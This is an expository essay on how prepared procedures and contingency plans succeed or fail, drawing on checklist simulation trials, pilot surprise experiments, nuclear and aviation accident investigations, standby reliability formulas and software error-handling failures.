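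How much a safe hold disrupts a mission depends heavily on when it happens. When Cassini entered one after more than six years at Saturn, engineers did not expect it to resume full operations before a planned flyby of the moon Titan. The mission had 53 more Titan flybys ahead, so it could tolerate missing one. Juno entered safe mode twice on 4 April 2025, about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter and again 45 minutes after it. Pasadena Now's *JPL Engineers Restore NASA’s Juno Spacecraft After Safe Mode Events at Jupiter* (2025) reported a week later that Juno had resumed normal operations.

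Waiting can do more harm to spacecraft with electric engines, which may have to thrust for weeks or months to reach their destination. If one stops thrusting at the wrong time, it may arrive much later or need more propellant. Mission designers use the safe-mode records to plan for such interruptions. In *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025), the planned route allows for at most one interruption, which could begin at any of three points. Single interruptions made up about 90 percent of the possible missed-thrust scenarios in the case study, so this limit kept the calculation manageable while leaving out relatively few cases.

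A prepared response can also make matters worse. Hayden and Tumer describe how NEAR, a spacecraft on its way to orbit an asteroid, aborted an engine burn because a normal jolt at ignition registered as a fault. The abort script was missing a command, and the spacecraft began to tumble and wasted fuel by firing its thrusters thousands of times.

The safe-mode database also has little data on periods when a spacecraft has no stable state to enter. For three Mars landers, it covers only the cruise to Mars, not the landing. A lander can usually enter a stable state and wait for advice during the cruise, but once it is falling through the atmosphere, it has to continue the landing.

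## What controlled experiments show about people following prepared procedures

The 107 pilot reports cannot show how a crew would have managed without its checklist, or with a better one, because each emergency happened only once. In a simulator, researchers can repeat an emergency with and without a checklist, or compare pilots who were warned about it with pilots who were not.

### Crisis checklists in simulated operating rooms

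Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding during surgery happen fairly often in large hospitals, but an individual surgeon or nurse may rarely face one. Arriaga, Gawande and colleagues tested whether written checklists help in such crises. As Medical Xpress (2013) reported, they recruited 17 teams of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with a mock surgeon. The teams worked through 106 crises in a simulated operating room. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and handled the others from memory.

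The teams missed 23 percent of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6 percent when using the checklists. Every team worked under both conditions and did better with the checklists, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result. However, the teams knew when they had a checklist and may have tried harder. Ninety-seven percent of the participants said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

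*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* lists two more results in the same direction. In a simulated intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key items staff performed from 7 to 9. On a simulated surgical ward, a cognitive aid (a checklist, pocket card or similar prompt) cut the share of critical steps that staff missed from 33 to 10 percent.

In the operating-room trial, the researchers chose the crises and supplied a suitable checklist for each, so the plan covered every crisis, which no plan does in a real hospital. The trial is good evidence that people carry out a suitable procedure more fully when they have it in writing, but it cannot show how often a suitable procedure exists. Researchers may also choose crises for practical reasons. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence*, which followed Arriaga's approach with 24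 teams, used four scenarios chosen partly because their checklists were feasible to show in augmented reality.

Less experienced doctors gained less in a larger trial. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* assigned 80 teams of residents (doctors still in specialist training) to manage 240 simulated emergencies with or without aids. Having the aids lowered the risk of missing an essential step by 9 percentage points, or 15 percent in relative terms. Those figures imply that teams missed about 60 percent of the essential steps without aids and about 51 percent with them.

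The reduction was 17 percentage points in a per-protocol analysis, which normally counts only the teams that did what the trial assigned them to do. The difference suggests that some teams had an aid and did not use it. But the larger figure may overstate the aids' benefit, because teams organised enough to pick up a checklist in a crisis may also be better at managing the crisis. In 4 percent of cases, teams used the wrong aid even though they had a fitting one. Measuring only whether a fitting branch exists would not detect this mistake.

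Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, note that clinicians in real hospitals, too, often have such aids available but use them inconsistently. They suspected that clinicians were unfamiliar with how the aids could help, and surveyed an anaesthesia department before and after the department introduced the aids.

*Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, a 2026 study of trauma teams, compared two ways of training for emergencies. One group trained with seven checklists. For some items, team members did the work first and then confirmed it aloud, and for others they acted as soon as somebody read the item out. The comparison group trained with a standard algorithm. Members' shared understanding of their teamwork improved by a similar amount in both groups. This measure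 covers how people think about working together, so it does not show whether either group would treat patients better.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, because real emergencies are rare and can't be scheduled. Even the meta-analysis *The impact of cognitive aids on resuscitation performance in in-hospital cardiac arrest* drew on simulated arrests. For routine surgery, by contrast, *Clinical use of an emergency manual* reports robust international evidence linking the World Health Organization's surgical checklist to fewer deaths and complications. Crisis checklists plausibly save lives, because teams using them miss fewer life-saving steps, but simulations can't show how many lives.

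### Plans that people make for themselves

The psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran have studied a simpler kind of conditional plan called an implementation intention, which has the form "if I meet this situation, I will do that". Someone who wants to take a daily pill might decide, "If I have finished breakfast, I will take it." In experiments, people who make such a plan tend to carry out their intentions more often than people who only set themselves the goal. The usual explanation is that the plan ties the action to a cue, so the cue brings the action to mind with little deliberation.

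This supports the basic idea of deciding in advance, but it concerns personal goals such as exercise and diet, not emergencies. The person who writes the plan also carries it out, so nobody has to interpret an approver's wording. The cue is usually familiar and easy to notice, such as finishing breakfast. In an emergency, a pilot may see an alarm and feel the aircraft shake without realising which of his practised responses applies.

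### Practised responses under surprise

Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies, but they often know roughly which one to expect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on an aerodynamic stall (in which the wings lose lift), low-level wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced these events both in the familiar form used in airline training and unexpectedly.

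The pilots coped with the familiar versions. *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?*, by Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert, reports that the pilots' actions and decisions varied more than would be expected from recurrent training. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise effects* reports that surprised pilots took longer to respond and performed the procedures less correctly. But the experiment did not report a check that the pilots had been surprised, so it could not firmly establish surprise as the cause.

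Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) made that criticism in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* and designed an experiment to avoid the problem. They told 20 airline pilots that a simulator session would have two parts, one on recovering from stalls and one on illusions of spatial disorientation. After practising the recovery procedure, each pilot faced the same stall twice, once after a warning and once when he believed the stall exercises were over. Half had the surprise stall first. The researchers used the simulator's data to score four parts of the procedure.

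| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who met the standard when warned | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly and avoid a second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Together, the pilots met the standard 46 times out of 80 when warned and 20 times out of 80 when surprised. No pilot met more of the standards when surprised than when warned, and the average time to the first response rose from about 2 to about 4 seconds. The pilots also rated themselves as much more surprised, so this time there was little doubt that the deception had worked.

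The procedure fitted the stall equally well both times. A plan can therefore fail even when it has the correct branch for an event and the executor practised it within the past hour, because he is expecting something else when the trigger comes. *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* (Schroeder et al., 2014) had already reported that surprised pilots struggled to apply procedures they had learned. But as Landman and colleagues point out, that study had no control condition to show that surprise was the cause.

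Landman's experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers asked the pilots to read a sickness scale beside the throttles just as the surprise stall began, so part of the delay comes from looking away from the instruments. The practice was short, and many pilots missed the standards even when warned, so Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist the effect. Surprise made the pilots follow the procedure less closely, but all of them recovered in the simulator without approaching a critical safety limit.

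### Practice that varies

The same research group then tested whether a different kind of practice would help, in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, practised coping with engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour of flying.

One group of pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated nearly identical practice runs. For the other group, the type of failure, its timing, the side affected and the wind varied. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after trying to deal with it once. They took longer to identify problems during practice.

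The main test combined the two kinds of failure at a new airport. The right engine gradually lost power after the start of the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised managing uneven thrust, but not landing in this condition. At low speed, adding power on the good engine could roll the aircraft further than its controls could correct. Pilots therefore had to anticipate the danger and either land at a higher speed or use less power on a steeper approach.

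Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight. Three pilots in that group responded to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made it worse.

A further test gave both groups an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that read progressively lower, and their performance did not differ measurably. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how uneven thrust, speed and controls interact, and they could apply this to a combination they had never met. The test did not show that varied practice made them better at handling surprises in general, but with only ten pilots in each group, it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

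The equivalent for the engineer's technician would be practising valve and fuse faults in unpredictable order. He would probably cope better with an unusual combination of the two, but would be no better prepared for a flooded control room.

The difference between nine landings and two is large, but it comes from 20 people whom the researchers tested immediately after practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. They had also moved three pilots to the predictable group to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random. Other changes to training have had smaller effects. *Negative transfer of training* compared "dynamic" and "freeze" formats for practising stall recovery. Training improved nearly every measure, but the formats differed little. Unexpectedly, pilots in the dynamic group felt more time pressure during a surprising stall.

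Pilots can also be taught a response to surprise itself. For *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study for Europe's aviation safety agency, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) worked with the airline KLM to develop a short default response and taught it to 40 KLM pilots. The pilots learned to settle themselves and take in the situation before committing to a diagnosis. Those who applied the technique were better at collecting information after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching combined with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, but NLR concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the technique to become more effective over time.

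All 40 pilots were volunteers, so the results may be better than they would be across the airline. In an earlier experiment, Haslbeck and colleagues compared volunteers with pilots whom the airline had picked at random and ordered to take part, and the volunteers were among the best rated. The researchers recommend against relying on volunteers, especially when participants might fail.

### Reactor crews beyond the text

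The stall and the operating-room crises each had a correct procedure. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) simulated nuclear power plant emergencies that the written procedures did not fully cover. Operators of American plants must work through these procedures step by step. The procedures specify what to check, how to interpret it and what to do. The study tested the view that operators therefore need only read and follow the steps.

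Crews at two plants took part during their regular retraining, and up to 11 crews from each plant faced each of two emergencies. The crews usually had four or five members and included both the plants' working crews and crews of other staff. The researchers analysed videotapes of 38 cases, looking for moments when a crew had to explain the plant's behaviour or plan a response without explicit instructions.

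One emergency began with a leak from the high-pressure reactor coolant system into a low-pressure system that removes leftover heat. A relief valve then sent the leaking coolant to a tank inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. When the tank broke, alarms showed radiation in the containment, which usually points to an ordinary leak there, so the procedures led the crews towards the instructions for that kind of leak.

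At one plant, those instructions eventually told crews to try to identify and isolate the leakage, without explaining how. The other plant had a procedure for the actual type of leak, but some crews never reached the step that led to it, and others reached that step when the readings did not meet its condition. The procedure also did not cover the coolant that had leaked through a heat exchanger into a third system.

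Most crews used plant diagrams and alarm printouts to look for the sources of the leaks on their own. They also had to keep working through the official procedures to cool and depressurise the reactor. Some noticed that they were following an unproductive loop in the procedures and found a quicker path. To do this, they had to understand the purpose of the steps and how the procedures linked together, as well as the plant.

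In the other emergency, the plant lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor, while a relief valve leaked even though its indicator showed it as closed. At one plant, the crews restored the feedwater, and the rules then required them to return to an earlier procedure. Some of its steps would have undone the repair, but most crews recognised this and skipped them. A background document for the procedures had warned that operators would need to use their judgement at this point.

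At the other plant, the feedwater never came back. A caution in the procedure allowed crews to start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Starting it would counter the leaking valve but might delay the recovery of cooling. Most crews did not realise that the choice was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two goals. Most let conditions worsen until they reached a limit for which the procedure gave more explicit instructions. An approver who wants an executor to use discretion may therefore have to do more than mention it in a caution, particularly if the rest of the plan has led the executor to wait for instructions.

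Some crews also made errors of judgement. In every scenario, at least one crew, or about one in ten, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and taking suitable action. Two crews decided not to start the safety system because they attributed falling readings to normal cooling, when the valve was leaking. From inside the control room, their reasoning looked much like that of the crews that correctly skipped steps.

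Roth and colleagues concluded that procedures had greatly reduced, but not removed, the need for operators to work out their own diagnosis and response. They expected the same kinds of gaps in other emergencies. Procedure writers could add a branch for each gap the study found, but several of the gaps were in the links between existing procedures, so they would need to check every addition against the rest.

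The study cannot show how often such gaps occur, because the researchers built the emergencies to contain them. They timed the coolant leak so that the procedures would misdirect the crews. The crews also had reason to expect trouble because they were in a training session. Above all, the researchers could tell good departures from bad ones because they had created the faults themselves, knowledge that a crew in a real emergency would not have. The 38 cases also do not establish whether plants would be safer on average if operators had more freedom to depart from the procedures.

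## What accident investigations found when procedures did not fit

Accident investigations can show in detail how a procedure failed to fit an event and what the crew did when lives depended on it. Simulator researchers know which fault they have introduced, but accident investigators have to work it out from wreckage, recordings and survivors' memories. They mostly study disasters and remarkable escapes, and seldom write long reports about crews that followed a checklist and landed normally, so investigations can't show how often procedures fit.

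### How a crew finds and follows a checklist

On a modern airliner, sensors detect most faults, and a screen displays an alert with the matching non-normal checklist. Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB, describe how this works on the Airbus A380:

1. The screen shows the most urgent alert first. Red means that the crew must act immediately, and amber means that they should know about the fault and deal with it when they can.
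2. One pilot flies. The other reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. For some switches, both pilots must agree that it is the right one before anybody touches it.
3. The crew finish one procedure before starting the next, unless a more urgent alert interrupts.
4. When no procedures remain, a status page lists the equipment that no longer works and any steps left for the descent or landing.

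In a few emergencies, reading a checklist would take too long, so pilots memorize the first steps, which are called memory items. Other checklists are only in the quick reference handbook, and the crew have to look them up.

Branch points in a checklist send the crew to different steps, and typically begin with a condition such as "if the alert remains displayed". Some checklists also have opt-out gates, which prompt the pilots to leave the checklist for something more pressing, such as landing.

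*Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) compared 11 sets of checklists from North American airlines. Each set contained 162 to 383 checklists, and 13 to 36 percent of these were for problems that the aircraft does not alert pilots to. Pilots have to notice such a problem themselves and remember that a checklist for it exists.

Most checklists deal with one fault and take for granted that the rest of the aircraft works. Burian, in *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, lists further assumptions that designers make, often without stating them, and gives cases in which each was wrong:

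| What designers assume | What happened |
|---|---|
| The crew will read the signs correctly | In simulators, crews saw a low oil pressure alert and used that checklist, when the engine had stopped |
| A checklist exists | A Boeing 737 crew whose airspeed and altitude displays disagreed found nothing that applied |
| The crew can find it | In 1980, a Saudi Arabian crew searched the "Abnormal" section for a fire checklist filed under "Emergency" |
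| There is time to read it | In 1988, a crew whose aircraft had lost 18 feet of fuselage did all or much of 17 checklists in 13 minutes, largely from memory |
| It will solve the problem | An Alaska Airlines crew completed every relevant checklist in 2000 and still had trouble with the tail surface that controls pitch |

Burian concludes that a perfect checklist is impossible, because no single list can suit every condition in which a crew might need it. Better indexes and clearer wording would help with some of these cases, but not much when several systems fail at once.

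### Qantas 32: too many procedures at once

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in an engine of a Qantas A380 about four minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. One fragment cut wiring in the wing, and another cut a bundle under the fuselage that included backup wiring for some of the same systems.

The first alert was for an overheated turbine. The procedure required the crew to reduce that engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. A fire warning then appeared for a second or two and vanished, and the 30 seconds began again. The crew shut the engine down and tried to discharge both fire extinguisher bottles, but received no confirmation from either, even after repeating the procedure. One bottle had discharged, but the damage had cut the wires needed to discharge the other and to confirm the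 discharge of both.

Alerts kept arriving for the hydraulics, electrics, brakes, flight controls and fuel. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* reports more than 50. The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew asked for a place to circle while they worked through the list. They expected this to take 30 minutes, but it took about 50 minutes.

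Early on, the pilots doubted the list because the damage was on the left, but one alert concerned a hydraulic system powered by the engines on the right. They opened the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed whether the alert system had failed, and decided to follow the procedures as they appeared. Airbus later confirmed that every alert corresponded to a real condition.

But they did not follow all of them. The engine failure procedure had included a transfer of fuel between tanks. When further fuel alerts appeared, the crew studied the fuel display for about eight minutes at one stage and decided against any more transfers, because they couldn't be sure that the pipes and tanks were intact. The second officer had also seen fuel pouring from the left wing, so the crew had good reason to think that transferred fuel might not stay in the aircraft.

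The crew's decision left the aircraft unbalanced. In later simulator tests, pilots could control it with every fuel imbalance they tried, and they rated the effect as minor. This supports the crew's choice, although nobody tested what transferring fuel through the damaged system would have done.

The landing calculation exposed another weakness in planning for single faults. The crew entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight into a program that calculates landing distance, and it gave no result. At or below that weight, the program added a safety margin for each failure. If each margin were 10 percent, for example, nine failures would multiply the distance by 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, before counting the failures' own effects. The crew then entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher. Above the maximum landing weight, the program applied the margin only once,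 so it calculated that the heavier aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. The crew landed on that basis and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody on board was hurt.

Each margin was sensible for a single fault, but together they could have led the crew to stay in the air or fly to a more distant airport. Airbus has since changed the program.

The flight had advantages that an approver could not count on. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual two. The extra three were a relief second officer and two senior captains who were there for a training check. The aircraft could also keep flying for almost two hours. Even with five pilots, the crew cancelled an emergency call from the cabin because they mistook its horn for another system alert.

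The ATSB judged that the crew had acted competently and followed standard procedures, so it evidently did not consider setting aside the fuel transfers a breach. The investigators had little direct evidence of how the pilots reached that decision. Debris had cut the wiring that the crew needed to shut down the outer left engine, so it ran for about three hours after landing. The voice recorder also kept running and recorded over the earlier conversation. The investigators reconstructed the order of events from other data and the pilots' memories. QF32 (2013), the captain's website, praises the official report's account of what the pilots did but says the report does not explain why or how they did it.

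### Swissair 111: a trigger that fitted two checklists

Swissair 111 left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998. While it was cruising, the pilots smelled something unusual in the cockpit. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* gives the sequence:

| Minutes and seconds after the smell | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:36 | The pilots judge that there is visible smoke |
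| 3:37 | They report smoke and ask to divert, naming Boston |
| 4:58 | They choose Halifax, which is much closer |
| 10:16 | They decide to dump fuel before landing |
| 13:07 | They switch off the cabin's electrical supply |
| 13:31 | The autopilot disconnects and other systems start to fail |
| 14:04 | They declare an emergency |
| 20:40 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 229 people on board |

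A fire was spreading above the cockpit ceiling, where the pilots couldn't see it. They had agreed that the smoke came from the air conditioning. Swissair had one checklist for air conditioning smoke and another for smoke of unknown origin.

The manufacturer had dropped the air conditioning smoke checklist from its operating manual in 1993 because the checklist for unknown smoke included the same steps. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *SR 111 Investigation Report* says Swissair kept both because the checklist for unknown smoke cut power to many services and made the aircraft harder to fly. The airline wanted crews to avoid it if they were completely certain that the smoke came from the air conditioning. This was reasonable if crews could identify the source, but people can feel certain when they are mistaken, and the requirement gave these pilots no further test to apply.

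Choosing the other checklist at once might not have helped much. BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, reproduces the Canadian investigators' finding that the checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete. If the pilots had started it at the first smell and finished in 20 minutes, they would have been done about 40 seconds before the aircraft hit the water, and several minutes after its systems began to fail. Heading straight for the airport would also have been too late. *SR111 report released*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes another official finding that, from any point after the first smell, landing at Halifax would have taken longer than the time available.

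The pilots' early calm is hard to understand in hindsight because they knew less than readers do now. The smoke they first noticed had seemed to disappear, and nobody had reported a smell in the cabin. The Flight Safety Foundation (2001) reports that smoke and odours rarely develop into uncontrolled fires, but that when they do, crews usually have very little time. A crew that treated every odd smell as a fire would usually be wrong, and would sometimes take on the risks of a hurried landing unnecessarily. An investigation of one fatal fire cannot show whether the lives saved would outweigh those risks, because it does not include the flights on which a smell did not lead to a fire.

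The investigators therefore aimed much of their criticism at the checklist. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that crews be able to complete checklists for unexplained smoke quickly enough to minimise the chance of a fire starting or spreading. AeroSafety World's *Checking the Checklists* (2016) says this accident did more than almost any earlier one to change the industry's guidance, which now has a common template. Burian describes one remedy, which is to tell crews at several points in a smoke checklist to abandon it and concentrate on landing if the situation is uncontrollable. Crews can follow this branch without knowing the cause of the smoke, but they still have to recognise that the situation is becoming uncontrollable.

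### United 232: a failure that nobody wrote a procedure for

On 19 July 1989, a large rotating disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces, and the aircraft had no manual backup.

The designers had run the hydraulic lines along different routes, and one working system was enough to fly and land the aircraft. The certification rule required that no single engine failure or probable combination of failures endanger the aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline all considered losing every hydraulic system so unlikely that it needed no procedure.

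That judgement is sound only if the systems fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each one fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would occur on the same flight once in a trillion flights. But if an engine burst disables all three systems on one flight in 100 million, losing them this way is 10,000 times as likely as losing them independently. An approver who wants to leave out a combination of failures as improbable therefore has to ask what single event could cause them all.

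While the crew worked through the engine shutdown checklist, the flight engineer saw that hydraulic pressure and fluid were at zero. They tried an emergency generator and a backup pump, but the pump had no fluid to move. They then called the airline's maintenance base, which had nothing to add. Flight operations staff suggested another airport, but too late to change the plan. An executor gains little by going back to an approver who knows no more about the problem.

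Meanwhile, the captain had found that reducing power on the left engine levelled the wings. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles of the two remaining engines, steering by giving one more power than the other and varying the power to limit the aircraft's slow pitching. Forty-four minutes after the burst, they reached a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but the right wing dropped and the aircraft broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

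The investigators then tested whether a procedure would have helped by having experienced DC-10 pilots fly the same failure in a simulator. The pilots could generally control the speed, direction or touchdown point one at a time, but controlling all three together was virtually impossible. The NTSB concluded that crews could not be trained to land safely in this condition, and that the crew's performance had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

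Once the hydraulics had failed, there was no strong policy, which in planning theory means one guaranteed to reach the goal. The manufacturer could only offer advice, and it sent what the simulator pilots had learned to all DC-10 operators. A change to the hydraulic system, which the regulator made compulsory, was the more useful remedy, because adding a branch is the wrong fix when the executor has too little left to carry it out.

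### From diagnosing events to protecting functions

Nuclear power stations changed their procedures more fundamentally after an accident in 1979. Until then, reactor operators mostly used event-based procedures, which required them to identify what had gone wrong, such as a broken pipe or a lost pump, and then open the procedure for that event. If they identified the wrong event, they could follow every later step correctly and still do harm.

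At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel suggested the valve had closed, because it showed the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's position. The operators had learned to expect pressure and water level to fall together when a reactor lost coolant. Pressure fell, but because of where the leak was, the level gauge they relied on read high. They concluded the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps refilling it. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

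Symptom-based procedures let operators act before they have a diagnosis. In the version written for American reactors built by Westinghouse, they monitor six functions, in order of priority:

| Function | What the operators check |
|---|---|
| Stopping the chain reaction | Has the reactor shut down, and is it staying shut down? |
| Cooling the core | Is water still carrying heat away from the fuel? |
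| Removing heat from the system | Can the steam generators take that heat away? |
| Protecting the vessel and pipes | Are pressure and temperature within safe limits? |
| Protecting the containment | Is the building around the reactor still able to hold radioactive material? |
| Keeping the right amount of coolant | Is there too little water, or too much? |

For each function, a short decision tree turns instrument readings into a colour, from green for satisfactory to red for an extreme threat. If a function turns red, the operators stop what they are doing and start the procedure for restoring it. If two are red, they start with the higher-priority one.

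Suppose a pump fails, a valve jams and a power supply trips, and together these faults stop water reaching the steam generators. The operators do not need a procedure written for that combination. They see that the status of heat removal is red and try each available way of supplying water in turn. If none works, they can inject cold water directly into the reactor system and release the heat through relief valves.

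This is why a short set of procedures can cover combinations of failures that nobody listed. A hundred components can fail in 4,950 pairs, but six functions with three degrees of trouble each need at most 18 procedures. Many combinations lead to the same procedure.

Operators still try to identify the event once the vital functions are safe, because they can't repair a leak without knowing where it is. The crews that Roth and colleagues studied had difficulty partly in this more event-specific part of the procedures.

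The symptom-based approach also depends on the response to a symptom helping whatever the cause. Electricity grids rely on the same idea. If power stations fail, the grid's frequency drops, and automatic equipment disconnects some customers until demand matches supply. The equipment can do this without identifying which station failed or why.

On 28 April 2025, automatic plans to disconnect customers failed to prevent a blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report that October. Voltage rose sharply, and generators disconnected one after another, which pulled the frequency down. The plans triggered correctly and disconnected customers as intended, but within seconds both countries' mainland grids had collapsed. Disconnecting customers helps to restore frequency, but it also lightens the load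 on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The plans did not address the high voltage that was causing the generators to disconnect.

### Fukushima: procedures without readings

Symptom-based procedures need working instruments and at least one usable way to restore each function. The operators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan lost much of both on 11 March 2011. An earthquake cut the station's outside power, the three running reactors shut down, and diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power, which cut the control room lights and nearly all the instruments. Unit 3 kept some battery power for longer.

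The operators could no longer tell which functions were failing. Staff collected car batteries and wired them to the gauges. The revived water-level gauge in Unit 1 indicated that water still covered the fuel, long after the fuel had very likely been exposed. The gauge compared the reactor's water level with a separate column of water, and heat had probably boiled some of that column away.

Unit 1 also had a cooling system that could run without pumps. Its valves closed automatically if the circuit for detecting a broken pipe lost power. This default makes sense when a pipe has broken, because it stops the leak, but here the tsunami had cut the power and there was no sign of a broken pipe. The valves shut off most of the cooling when the reactor needed it, and managers at the site's emergency centre believed for hours that the system was running.

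The station's procedures for severe accidents assumed that operators could read the panels and work the valves from the control room. In the accident, in which the cores of all three reactors melted, workers instead had to study drawings and enter dark, radioactive buildings to open valves by hand and release pressure from the containment.

American regulators responded in March 2012 by ordering nuclear stations to prepare for losing all normal AC power and the usual supply of cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. Under the industry's three-stage strategy, called FLEX, operators first rely on installed equipment, including batteries. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site, and later receive more from two national depots in Memphis and Phoenix.

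Like the symptom-based procedures, FLEX does not depend on the cause of the failure. A portable pump can replace a flooded or burnt one if its hose fits and workers can reach the connection. The plan also assumes that enough people are available to move the equipment and connect it before the batteries run down.

The standard planning case in the nuclear industry's guidance assumes that protected batteries and the panels that distribute their power survive the initial event. Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima lost both. The guidance partly allows for such a loss by having plants keep instructions for reading vital sensors with hand-held meters, so that operators can find out which function to restore if the control room loses power.

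## What software failures show about branches that are rarely used

Branches in a plan can decay without anyone noticing, because they seldom run. For example, the portable pumps that American nuclear stations keep for emergencies may sit in storage for years. A seal can perish or a battery go flat in that time, and nobody will know until somebody tries to start the pump. A branch's surroundings can also change, as when a station replaces the pipe fitting that the pump's hose connects to. The first real use often comes during an emergency, when people have little time for repairs.

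In engineering, a latent defect is a fault that stays hidden until the part containing it is first used. Software is a good place to study these defects because large programs contain thousands of error-handling branches, and many development teams keep public records of what went wrong.

### The chance that a standby is broken

Reliability engineers have a standard formula for equipment that stands idle between tests. Let λ be the rate at which hidden failures occur and τ the time between tests. If the equipment worked at the last test, the chance that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, and averages about λτ/2. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, also derives the exact average, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ).

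For example, an emergency generator that develops one hidden failure every ten years has a λ of 0.1 per year:

| Time between tests | λτ/2 | Exact average chance of being broken |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One year | 5% | 4.8% |
| Five years | 25% | 21% |
| Twenty years | 100% | 57% |

The short formula works well for monthly tests but badly for long intervals between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the formula assumes a constant failure rate and tests that leave the equipment as good as new.

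Software meets these assumptions only in part. Code does not wear out. A bug is usually there from the start or appears when somebody changes the program or something connected to it, so the number of changes since the last test matters more than the number of months. A successful test covers only the conditions the testers tried. The event that triggers the branch may also break it, as when a program runs out of memory and its emergency code needs memory to run.

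A spare copy of a program helps less than a spare generator. If two generators fail independently and both are tested once a year, the average chance that both are broken is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.3 percent. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs, so one event can make both fail, much as one engine burst disabled all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems.

Vatn notes that the main international standard for safety systems, IEC 61508, quantifies only random hardware failures. A Norwegian method called PDS adds a term for systematic failures that stays the same however often the system is tested. If that term were 5 percent for the generator, monthly tests would reduce the total to about 5.4 percent, and more frequent tests could never reduce it below 5 percent. The formula is still a fair guide to the parts of a software plan that expire with time, such as an emergency password.

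### Errors that the software had already reported

When a program cannot open a file or reach another computer, it normally signals an error, and a piece of code called an error handler runs. The handler is a contingency branch triggered by the error.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied what happens when these branches run in real use. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. The researchers called 48 of these failures catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access or data. They traced each failure from the first fault to the final damage, and reproduced 73 of the 198.

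In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected and signalled an error that need not have been serious, but the error-handling code responded incorrectly.

| What was wrong | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only recorded it in a log | 25% |
| The handler shut everything down for too wide a range of errors | 8% |
| The developers had left the handler unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
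| The handler had another fault that running it once in a test would have exposed | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex fault | 34% |
| Error handling was not at fault | 8% |

One of the unfinished handlers took down a working cluster of 4,000 computers. In another case, an error interrupted a database while it was splitting a large table in two. The database had removed the old table's entry but had not yet created the new ones. The handler only wrote "split failed" in the log, so the data was lost. The developers fixed this by making the handler try the split again.

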